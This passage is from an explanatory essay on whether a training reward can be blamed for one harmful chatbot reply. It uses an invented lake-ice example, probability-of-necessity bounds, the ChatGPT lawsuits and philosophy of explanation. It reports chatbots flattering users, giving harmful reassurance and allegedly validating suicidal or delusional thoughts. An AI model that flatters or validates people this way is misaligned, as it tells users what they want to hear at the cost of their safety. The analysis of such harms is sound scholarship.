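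The researchers then tried to filter out the cause with a method from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which compares a model's internal activity on each training pair with the change in activity that accompanies the unwanted behaviour. According to Blank and colleagues, the method's developers had eliminated 63% of a different bad behaviour by removing 30,000 examples. Removing 60,000 made no real difference to sycophancy. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the data, was enough to produce the full effect. In a case like this, the dataset as a whole can explain the higher rate even though no particular example in it is necessary.

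### Attribution to a reward

No published method seems to estimate how much a particular reward signal contributed to the probability of a single output. The closest work concerns rollouts, the answers that a model generates and is scored on during reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for instance, describes a way to score rollouts by their influence, but it uses these scores to discard unhelpful rollouts during training, not to explain an answer afterwards.

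In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution methods could find a deliberately planted cause. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During reinforcement learning, some of the rollouts containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus. These boosted rollouts were a real cause of the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without them lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many random rollouts had no effect.

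The attribution methods could not reliably find them. At the level of training steps, they did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignored "QZXBT", did about as well. For individual rollouts, the results differed between training runs, and in one case they changed when Nautiyal generated new answers from the same model. The test covered only one small model and one artificial behaviour, but a nonsense word should be easier to trace than flattery, which can affect a whole reply.

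The effect of removing a reward is also harder to calculate than the effect of removing a document. Without the reward, the model would have learned something different early on, so it would have written different answers later and received different scores for them. OpenAI's audit in the goblin case showed which words the reward favoured, but could not determine how much the reward contributed to any one answer. In the lake case, the developer could repeat the update without the approval signal and give both models the woman's message. It would need to do this with several seeds, because two training runs with the same rewards can differ by a few percentage points on a single message.

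## How likely is it that a training signal caused a particular case?

In the lake example, the new version of the chatbot gave harmful reassurance to 120 people in a thousand, and the old version gave it to 40. The excess fraction is the share of the new rate that exceeds the old one, which here is (120 − 40)/120, or two thirds. This does not show that the update was two-thirds likely to have caused the injured woman's reply, because the excess fraction compares two groups of people, and she is one person who used only one version.

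The relevant measure for her is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that did occur would not have occurred without the suspected cause. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) also calls it the "probability of causation." This probability equals the excess fraction only under certain assumptions, some of which are doubtful for chatbots.

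### Three arrangements with the same rates

If each of the thousand users of the new version had also sent the message to the old version, some would have received harmful reassurance from both versions, some from only the new one, some from only the old one and some from neither. Nobody can observe these four groups, because each user talked to only one version. The table shows three ways the users could be divided among them.

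| Harmful reassurance from | Additions only | Unrelated draws | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 40 | about 5 | 0 |
| The new version only | 80 | about 115 | 120 |
| The old version only | 0 | about 35 | 40 |
| Neither version | 880 | about 845 | 840 |
| Probability that the update was necessary | 67% | 96% | 100% |

In the first arrangement, the update left the original 40 harmful replies in place and added 80. In the second, the old version's reply would have been a random draw, unrelated to the one the user actually got. In the third, the 40 people who would have received harmful replies from the old version did not receive them from the new one, but 120 others did. In all three arrangements the old version gives 40 harmful replies and the new version gives 120, so measuring the two rates more precisely cannot show which arrangement is right.

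If the woman's message were replayed many times on the old version, the reply would be harmless 96% of the time. That figure is the probability of necessity in her case only if the randomness behind the reply she received would not have carried over to the old version.

A reward for agreement could produce something like full replacement. Suppose the messages now differ, and half the users sound keen to cross the ice while half sound reluctant. The old version reassures none of the keen users and 8% of the reluctant ones. The new version has learned to tell people what they want to hear, so it reassures 24% of the keen users and none of the reluctant ones. The averages are still 4% and 12%, but all 120 of the new version's harmful replies go to users the old version would not have reassured.

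### The lowest and highest possible values

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much the two rates establish by themselves. Let P_old and P_new be the rates of harmful reassurance, and let B be the share of users who would have received it from both versions. The probability of necessity (PN) is then (P_new − B)/P_new. B cannot be larger than either rate. It also cannot be negative, or smaller than P_old + P_new − 1, because the groups have to fit into the same thousand people. Putting these limits into the formula gives

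max(0, P_new − P_old)/P_new ≤ PN ≤ min(P_new, 1 − P_old)/P_new

For the lake, the lower bound is 0.08/0.12, or two thirds, and the upper bound is 0.12/0.12, or 1. For the message where the rate of flattery rose from 40% to about 69%, the bounds are about 42% and 87%. If the rate had risen only from 4% to 5%, the bounds would be 20% and 100%, which rules out very little.

The bounds assume exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that the version a user got had nothing to do with how that user's conversation would have gone under either version. Random assignment ensures this. The assumption also holds in the lake example, because all two thousand people send the same message under the same settings.

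Tian and Pearl get a single value by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the update never turned a harmful reply into a harmless one. B then equals P_old, and the probability of necessity equals the excess fraction. Monotonicity is often a reasonable assumption for a poison, which rarely protects anyone from the disease it causes. It is less safe for a reward that teaches a model to agree, since agreeing with a cautious user means giving a warning.

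Without monotonicity, two thirds is the minimum for the lake, but more information about the users can raise it. If an investigator separated the keen users from the reluctant ones, she would find that the old version never reassured a keen user, so the probability of necessity is 1 for every keen user who received reassurance. She could also find that a particular user belonged to a group whose rate had not changed, in which case the minimum for that user would be zero, whatever the average was.

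### One draw between two answers

An investigator who knows how the system drew its answers can calculate B instead of assuming it. Suppose the model chose between two answers, "reassure" and "warn", in a single draw using the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to each answer's log-probability and picks the answer with the higher total.

The new version then reassures whenever the noise for "reassure" exceeds the noise for "warn" by more than log(0.88/0.12), about 1.99. For the old version, the difference has to exceed log(0.96/0.04), about 3.18. Every draw that makes the old version reassure therefore makes the new one reassure too. Of the draws that make the new version reassure, one third (0.04/0.12) would also have made the old version reassure, so the probability of necessity is exactly two thirds.

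This follows because the Gumbel-max model switches only to an answer that became relatively more probable. Oberst and Sontag (2019) call this property counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, and they prove that it implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes. The other stable noise models that Ravfogel and colleagues mention therefore also give two thirds.

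The figure can be higher for a whole reply, which is a long series of draws, each from thousands of tokens. Once the two versions pick different words, the noise at each later position applies to a different sentence, so the rest of the reply is close to a fresh draw. That would tend to move the figure from 67% towards 96%. The figure cannot fall below 67%, because Tian and Pearl's lower bound holds for any way of drawing the answers that produces these two rates.

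### Before and after GPT-5.1

In one real example, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. If the old rate was 1, the new rate was 2.75, so the excess fraction is 1.75/2.75, or about 64%. Use of "gremlin" rose by 52%, so its excess fraction is 0.52/1.52, or about 34%.

The 64% figure comes from comparing two periods, and more than the model may have changed between them, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was 64% likely to be responsible for a particular mention of a goblin. A new fantasy game or a different mix of users could also bring more goblins into the conversations. If the figure counts words rather than replies, a single story with ten goblins in it counts ten times as much as a passing metaphor. An A/B test that randomly assigned users to the two models during the same week would remove most of these doubts, but not the one about whether to count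 words or replies.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure the combined effect of the many differences between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor, not the effect of the Nerdy reward alone. Calculating an excess fraction for the reward would require knowing how often goblins appeared after the same training without it, and OpenAI has not reported that rate.

### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison can change the answer more than any of the assumptions so far. Suppose, as in the invented breakdown of the GPT-4o update, that the lake update consisted of a new approval signal and a weaker penalty on flattery. The new version's 12% then has a different excess fraction against each alternative:

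| Alternative to the new version | Its rate | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | 4% | 67% |
| The same update without the approval signal | 6.4% | 47% |
| The same update with the old penalty kept | 7.7% | 36% |
| A rival company's chatbot (invented) | 10% | 17% |
| A chatbot that always warns | 0% | 100% |

Someone who asks whether the approval signal caused the reply needs the second row. The first row is easier to obtain because the developer probably still has the old version, but it measures the effect of the whole update. In a dispute, each side has reason to prefer a different row. The developer might point out that a rival's users face nearly the same risk, and the injured woman might reply that a careful company would have built a chatbot that warns.

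### Cases that would have happened anyway

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned since the late 1980s that the excess fraction can differ from the share of cases to which a cause contributed. It leaves out every case that would have occurred without the cause, even if the cause contributed to it.

In the first arrangement in the table above, 40 users would have received harmful reassurance from either version. The old version might have reassured them because it had too little information about ice, and the new one because the users seemed to want to go. In that case, the approval signal helped produce all 40 of the new version's replies. The excess fraction counts none of them, so it can't support the statement that the signal "played no part" in a third of the cases.

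Timing makes the difference larger. Suppose people ask the chatbot about the ice every morning for a 60-day winter and stop at the first harmful reassurance. About 91% would get one from the old version, and almost everybody would get one from the new version. The excess fraction for the whole winter is therefore only about 9%. Yet if each morning's reply is a draw between two answers under the Gumbel-max model, two thirds of the first reassurances came on a morning when the old version would have warned. Most of these people got the bad reply earlier than they would have with the old version. That can matter a great deal, because ice that is safe on one day may not be safe on another.

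Greenland and Robins developed this point for diseases. Exposure to a chemical may give someone cancer years earlier than they would otherwise have developed it. Counting the people who have fallen ill by the end of a study misses that harm. The number of cases the exposure accelerated depends on the biology and can't be determined from disease rates alone.

### From the reply to the fall

The woman's injury is one step further from the training signal than the reply she received. Suppose that 1% of people who receive harmful reassurance fall through the ice, and so do 0.2% of those who receive a warning, because some of them go onto the ice anyway. The excess fraction for this second step is (1 − 0.2)/1, or 80%.

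If monotonicity holds at both steps and the update affects falls only through the reply, the probability that she would have been safe without the update is 2/3 × 4/5, or about 53%. Among everyone who falls, including those who ignored a warning, that probability is only about 22%. Explaining her injury only by the fact that the update tripled the rate of bad replies therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. In a real case, the second step is likely to be harder to estimate, because a developer can replay a conversation but not a person's decision to walk across a lake.

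### General and specific causation

Courts have long faced the same problem with drugs and chemicals. US lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's harm. In a civil case, a claimant normally has to prove both, usually by showing that each is more likely than not.

Group statistics are often the best evidence available, so courts have looked for a way to apply them to individual cases. The excess fraction equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk (the new rate divided by the old). It exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this threshold as a criterion for legal responsibility. In 1995, for example, a US federal appeals court ruled against families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin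 for their children's limb defects, because their experts had not shown that the drug more than doubled the risk. The lake update, with a relative risk of 3, would meet this threshold.

Tian and Pearl's bounds make precise the critics' main objection to "doubling of risk". If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half, but the probability can also be above one half when the relative risk is lower. At a relative risk of 1.5, it could be anywhere from one third to 1 when the harm is rare. Courts that require a relative risk above 2 are in effect assuming monotonicity. They are also ignoring cases in which the exposure only made the harm happen sooner, which was Greenland and Robins's complaint.

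The threshold also treats people in the same position very unevenly. If the update had raised the rate from 4% to 7.9%, at least 39 of the 79 harmful replies would not have happened without it, yet none of the 79 users could have proved their case this way. If it had raised the rate to 12%, all 120 users who received harmful replies could have done so, including as many as 40 whom the old version would also have misled.

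Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. Suppose an investigator replays the woman's message 200 times on each version and gets 24 harmful replies from the new one and 8 from the old. The estimated relative risk is 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.5, so the excess fraction could be anywhere from 28% to 85%. A developer with both sets of weights could cheaply run thousands of replays to narrow this range, an option epidemiologists rarely have.

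### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Lawsuits over ChatGPT now raise these questions about real deaths. In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 lawsuits from several counties to proceed together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) lists them. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI's design fostered psychological dependency. They blame features including heightened sycophancy, a persistent memory for personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to prolong conversations.

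To find out how much the training contributed, a court would need to compare ChatGPT with a version that had the same memory but different training. The petition argues that common issues outweigh the differences between the cases, partly because they involve the same product "and even version". That is a good reason to hear evidence about the design once instead of 12 times, but it helps mainly with general causation.

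*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. One of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. According to the complaint, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor. Habib says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the account is accurate, it identifies a feature particular to this user's conversations that general evidence of ChatGPT's sycophancy would not have revealed.

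The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from strict product liability. In earlier social media litigation, a federal court declined to treat whole platforms as products and examined their challenged functions one at a time, according to the National Law Review. If courts did the same with ChatGPT, each function would have its own baseline for comparison, such as the same chatbot without memory, and probably its own excess fraction.

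### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of his chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors going back several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that, to the extent anything can count as a "cause", his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the passage).

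None of these points settles the causal question alone. The chatbot could still have contributed despite the earlier risk factors, because some causes mainly harm people who are already vulnerable. The referrals to help are evidence of what ChatGPT often did in these conversations, but not of what effect its other replies had. If the family proves that ChatGPT validated his thoughts, it will still have to show that this affected the outcome.

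Both sides are arguing about ChatGPT as a whole, not about any one training signal. According to PolitiFact, Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of 24 and 25 April 2025, so the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in that update can't have affected anything ChatGPT wrote to him. Even if OpenAI's published explanation of why the update was sycophantic is correct, it doesn't apply to his case. Earlier training may have affected what ChatGPT wrote, and the family's lawyer says the GPT-4o model Adam used told people their every thought was right.

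### Two deaths and one set of conversations

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that case because of the state lawsuit.

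On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both lawsuits to continue. Legal Newsline reports that he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He made no finding about what caused either death.

Still, his distinction is the right one for estimating a probability of necessity. The two deaths involve the same user, model and conversations, so any training signal that affected one set of replies also affected the other. But a reply could have been necessary for one death and not for the other, so an investigator would need a separate estimate for each.

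The complaint also claims that the murder-suicide would not have occurred "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. To accept this, a court would have to compare what happened with a world in which he had no such relationship. The complaint separately alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users. Connecting that design to the deaths requires a comparison with a less flattering ChatGPT, and no replay can establish how Soelberg would have responded to that version over several weeks.

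### What the courts have decided so far

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer that blamed only the random draw would probably be making the barred argument, but it could still argue that its previous model, or a reasonably careful alternative, would have given the same reply.

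*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, predicts that causation will decide negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. No court appears to have ruled on causation in the ChatGPT cases by early December 2026. In an earlier case over the chatbot app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but such a ruling tests only whether the claims are adequately pleaded, as Rinkerman (2026) explains in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parties settled before the court considered the merits, so it did not rule on causation either.

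Some newer lawsuits may depend less on specific causation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. A state that challenges a company's general conduct can often rely on evidence about how the company's product treats users as a group, whereas a bereaved family has to show what caused one death. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

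The lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raise a different causal question. The plaintiffs mainly complain that OpenAI closed an account attributed to the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 without telling the police. Judging that claim requires asking what the police would have done after a warning, which has little to do with training rewards. OpenAI says the account's content did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

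On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT must enter the public record, except instructions for making weapons and one name (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). Outsiders will be able to read what ChatGPT wrote, but the order does not cover the other records they would need to replay the conversations on a version of ChatGPT that was trained differently.

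## Does what explains a tendency also explain its instances?

Anyone who estimates how likely it is that the lake update caused the chatbot's reply to the injured woman assumes that training can be a cause of a single reply. The claim that training incentives explain tendencies but not individual incidents may seem to deny this. On a strong version of the claim, an incentive explanation gives no information about why any individual incident happened. On a weak version, it gives part of the cause but not what distinguishes the incident from similar conversations that ended well. If a developer tells the woman that a new reward made the chatbot flatter people, she has learned nothing about her own case on the strong version, and something true but incomplete on the weak one.

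### The classroom and the smokers

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober gave one of the best-known arguments for separating the two kinds of explanation. Suppose a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Explaining that would require describing how Sam learned to read. Under a different rule, Sam would have read just as well but might have had different classmates.

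Sober thought that natural selection has the same limit. It can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but one giraffe has a long neck because of the genes it inherited and the way it developed. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim more exactly: selection can't explain why an organism has the traits it does rather than that same organism having different ones.

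A year after Sober's book, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, the rate at which a disease occurs in a population. Doctors want to know why this patient got this disease at this time, so they usually compare sick people with healthy ones. Rose pointed out that such comparisons can't detect a cause that everyone is exposed to. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would separate the people who got it from those who didn't. He gave a real example from Scotland, where all the drinking water is soft and there was no discernible relation between its softness and local death rates from cardiovascular disease. A relation appeared only when he looked at the whole of the UK, where the water varies much more.

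An investigator of the lake incident could make the same mistake. If she compares the 120 users of the new version who got harmful reassurance with the 880 who didn't, all of them used a model with the same training, so training will seem to make no difference. If she adds the users of the old version, she will see the effect of training, because the new version produced 75% of the harmful replies (120 of 160), compared with 48% of the other replies (880 of 1,840).

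Rose's smokers are a counterexample to the strong version, although his distinction can seem to support it. A cause that all the cases share can be a cause of each of them. If everyone in a country smoked, smoking wouldn't explain why one man got lung cancer and his neighbour didn't, but it would still have caused most of the cancers, quite possibly including that man's.

Sober's classroom differs from the smoking case because the admission rule doesn't affect how well Sam reads, whereas smoke damages each smoker's lungs. Whether training explains a particular chatbot reply therefore depends largely on whether training acts on the process that produced the reply or only picks out replies that another process produced.

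### What wired the thermostat

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature in his house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat turns on the heater because somebody connected the two, and that earlier work is the structuring cause.

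Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement, and Dretske counts the hardware and programming conditions as the structuring causes. In the lake example, the woman's message was the trigger. Training was a structuring cause because it gave the model weights that make it respond to such a message with harmful reassurance 12% of the time.

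On Ludwig's account, a structuring cause is a cause of the same effect as the trigger, and it works by producing a condition that the trigger needs. If an electrician mistakenly connected a thermostat to a washing machine and the kitchen flooded on the first cold night, both the wiring and the cold would have caused the flood. Likewise, training would help explain why the system acted that evening, as the message does, and not only how the system was set up.

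Ludwig rejects Dretske's larger theory, which uses structuring causes to show how beliefs and desires explain what people do. In one objection, he imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We could explain this person's actions by their beliefs and desires, even though they have no learning history. Similarly, if someone could assemble an exact copy of the chatbot's weights without training anything, the copy would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Once the weights and the input are fixed, the history of the weights has no further effect on the reply. Training is therefore an indirect cause of the reply, but still a relevant one, because the actual weights would have been different without it.

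Ludwig also objects that a belief leads to different actions depending on a person's other beliefs and desires. The fact that reinforcement once linked the belief to one kind of movement therefore doesn't explain why it later produces another. Developers face a similar gap when a harmful answer is unlike anything they rewarded. If the approval signal had mostly rewarded praise for users' poems, someone would still have to show that it affected answers about ice. OpenAI had to show a similar effect for mentions of goblins. It had applied the reward under the Nerdy prompt, so it tracked mentions without that prompt.

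### The brittle glass and the icy road

Gilbert Ryle observed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when a stone breaks a glass, one can explain the break by mentioning the stone or by saying that the glass was brittle. For Ryle, calling the glass brittle means that it would shatter if something struck it, not that a second event inside the glass helped cause the break. He therefore treated this as a different sort of explanation from naming a cause, but it still explains why this glass broke, since the same stone would have bounced off a steel cup. In the same way, "The chatbot was prone to reassure people" helps explain its reply to the woman.

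The comparison isn't perfect, because a brittle glass nearly always breaks when a stone hits it hard, while the chatbot gave harmful reassurance to only 12% of the people who sent the message. People have also long suspected that dispositions explain nothing. In the standard joke, a doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, replies that even this answer gives a little information, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. Blaming a chatbot's disposition likewise rules out some alternatives, such as an employee's edit to the system prompt that morning, which was xAI's explanation for Grok's replies about South Africa.

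Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Whatever caused each of these is also a cause of the crash. One person may call the bald tyre "the cause", and another may choose the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the history matters most for their purposes. The driver's upbringing also contributed to many other journeys, most of which presumably ended safely, but it is still part of the history of this crash. Training is similarly part of the history of the woman's reply.

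Lewis's account also allows for chance. It counts one event as depending on another if the first would have been very much less probable without the second. Without the update, the woman's chance of getting harmful reassurance would have been 4% instead of 12%. Lewis doesn't say how large the difference has to be, but a threefold one seems a reasonable candidate. An update that raised the chance from 11.9% to 12% would be hard to call a cause of any particular reply on this basis.

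A defender of the strong version could answer that Lewis makes explanation too easy. By his own account, the history of the crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. The invention of the transistor would then help to explain what the chatbot told the woman. Lewis accepts such consequences but denies that all explanatory information is equally valuable. People look for the part of the history that they can remedy or blame someone for. A reward signal is a better candidate than the transistor because a developer can remove it and still have a chatbot. Even so, a small amount of explanatory information about a single incident is enough to refute the strong version, and information about training can provide that.

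### Could the same animal have had different traits?

Karen Neander began criticising Sober's argument in 1988. She thought the classroom resembled only a single round of selection, while evolution is cumulative. A complex organ such as an eye needs many mutations. When selection makes the first useful one common, there are many more animals in which the second can occur alongside it. Selection therefore affects which animals come into existence, as well as removing some that already exist. If that is right, past selection seems to be part of the reason a particular hawk has good eyes.

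Sober answered in 1995 that it matters exactly which contrast is being explained. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, reconstructs his reasoning with four organisms that reproduce without mating. Organism 1 has trait b and organism 2 has trait B. Selection favours b, so organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which also has b. If selection had favoured B, organism 2 would have survived instead and produced organism 4, with B. On this reasoning, selection can explain why organism 3 exists and organism 4 doesn't, but not why organism 3 has b rather than B, because organism 3 would never have existed if selection had favoured B.

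This works only if organisms 3 and 4 are different individuals. Mohan Matthen asked what entitled Sober to treat the actual and the alternative offspring as different in sexual reproduction, where they can share a parent. Sober's defenders now usually appeal to origin essentialism, which holds that an individual could not have had different parents. Helgeson argues that Sober's critics need a theory of identity as much as he does, because they have to explain why the two offspring would be the same animal.

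This difficulty rarely arises in everyday life. When someone says "If only I had trained harder, I might have finished that half-marathon", nobody asks whether the imagined finisher is the same person. Helgeson explains that we rely on continuity over time. We can trace the imagined runner back to before she chose a different training plan, when there was only one runner. We can't do this for organisms 3 and 4, because neither existed when the two histories separated.

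Philosophers still disagree about the biological question. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, argues that Sober and his defenders rely on a flawed counterfactual test of what is relevant to an explanation. Stegmann, in *What can natural selection explain?*, argues that selection can explain one kind of fact about individuals and their traits, and that this vindicates the explanatory claims of empirical studies of small-scale evolution. Some of the disagreement may be verbal. Helgeson (2013) accuses another critic, Bence Nanay, of talking past Sober's position.

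### Teaching the model or choosing its answers

These arguments concern organisms, and applying them to reinforcement learning is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning has a step like the admission rule, in which it scores the model's answers and favours some over others. But it then uses the scores to adjust the weights, and the same model writes the next answers. The favoured answers don't survive and have offspring. Adjusting the weights is closer to teaching Sam than to admitting him. If a teacher taught everyone in the room to read, her lessons would explain both why they can all read and why Sam can.

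Continuity over time is also easy to establish for a model. The lake chatbot existed before the update, so we can follow it back to the day the developer added the approval signal and ask what it would have been like otherwise, just as we can with the runner. The reward can therefore explain why this model flatters people rather than not, and Sober's argument gives no reason to deny it. Even if new weights make a new model, the reward would still explain why the developer's chatbot now flatters people.

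The identity problem arises again for a single output, but it matters little here. If a reply is just its wording, the text that reassured the woman could not have been a warning, because a warning would have been a different text. Training can't explain why those words are reassuring, but investigators want to know why she received reassurance rather than a warning, and she and her message are the same either way. Training can therefore be part of the answer, although the random draw limits how much it can explain.

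Sober's argument applies fully when a developer chooses among answers or models without using the choice to train them. In best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scored of several answers, the scoring explains why the user saw a flattering answer, but not why the model wrote it. Likewise, if a developer trains ten candidate models and releases the one that users like best, the users' preference explains why the released model flatters users, but not how that candidate came to do so.

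OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update involves both processes, which are easy to confuse because both depend on users' approval. The company released the update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it, which helps explain why a sycophantic model reached the public. The thumbs-up reward, if OpenAI is right about it, helps explain why the model was sycophantic.

Reinforcement learning also shares a limit with natural selection. Stahlman and Catania (2020) argue in *First Instances in Phylogenic and Ontogenic Selection* that selection can't produce the first instance of a behaviour, because the behaviour has to occur before selection can act on it. A reward can likewise only favour answers that the model already gives. In the idealised formula, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The old lake chatbot gave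 harmful reassurance 4% of the time before the approval signal existed, so that signal can't explain why it did.

After the first round, though, Neander's point about cumulative selection applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot opens 1% of its replies with lavish praise, and that one in 10,000 of those replies, and no others, tells the user that he is a prophet. The claim then appears once in a million replies, so a training run that samples 100,000 of them will probably never include it. If a reward for praise raises the share of such openings to 50%, the claim appears once in 20,000 replies, or about five times in the next 100,000. It can now be scored directly, and further training may make it common. The early rewards were not given for claims about prophets, but they helped to produce the answers that later rewards favoured. An investigator who looked only for a reward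 on that claim could miss how it became likely enough to be rewarded.

### Explaining an unlikely reply

Some theories of explanation imply that an outcome as improbable as the woman's reply can't be explained at all.

Carl Hempel developed the most influential account of explanation in the middle of the twentieth century. In his deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law of nature among its premises, and the conclusion is what it explains. Woodward notes that Hempel intended the model for particular events as well as general regularities. An event can't be deduced from a law that is only statistical, so for these cases Hempel required in 1965 that the premises make the event highly probable. On this account, penicillin explains a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection because nearly everyone who takes it recovers.

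By this standard, the model's weights and the woman's message could not explain any of the 120 harmful replies, though they could explain any of the other 880. Since most incidents that people investigate are improbable outcomes of ordinary use, Hempel's requirement would bring back something close to the strong version.

There are good reasons to reject the requirement. Michael Scriven had already pointed out in 1959 that paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. Doctors still explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that when a chance process has both likely and unlikely results, we understand the unlikely ones just as well as the likely ones, because either way we know the process and the probabilities it gave.

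Wesley Salmon added that high probability isn't enough either. A man who takes vitamin C will very probably recover from his cold within a week, but so will a man who doesn't. Salmon proposed that an explanation should instead identify the factors that change the probability. Within a class A, factor C is statistically relevant to outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The rate of harmful reassurance was 8% among all two thousand people who sent the lake message and 12% among those who used the new version, so the version is relevant. Salmon's explanation of the woman's case would include both that 12% and the 4% rate for the old version. It could not divide the users of the new version any further, because they all sent the same message under the same settings. Salmon later put more weight on causes than on statistics, and in *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978) he endorses the intuition that explaining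 a phenomenon essentially involves identifying its cause or causes.

In 1978, Peter Railton considered an extreme case, the radioactive decay of a single uranium atom. The atom's half-life is about 4.5 billion years, so its chance of decaying in any given year is roughly one in six billion. Railton's explanation derives this chance from the physics of the nucleus and then adds that the atom did decay. It doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it, and Railton thought a correct explanation shouldn't, because neither was true.

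The reply the woman received can be explained in this way. The weights and sampling settings gave her message a 12% chance of getting harmful reassurance. The update had raised that chance from 4%, and the draw then produced the reassurance. (Unlike the uranium's decay, the draw usually comes from a seed, so one could even deduce the reply from it.) For Jeffrey, Salmon and Railton, this process explains the one reply as well as the number of such replies in a thousand.

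Yet everything in this explanation except the result of the draw would also have been true if the chatbot had warned her. Lewis treats contrastive questions separately for this reason. He asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that a university in Melbourne had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy also helped cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than the others, because it would equally have helped cause a trip to any of them. A good answer must cite something in the actual history that would have been missing from the alternative. When a chance process could have gone either way, nothing before the draw meets this condition. Lewis concludes that we can explain a chance event, but not why it happened rather than the alternative.

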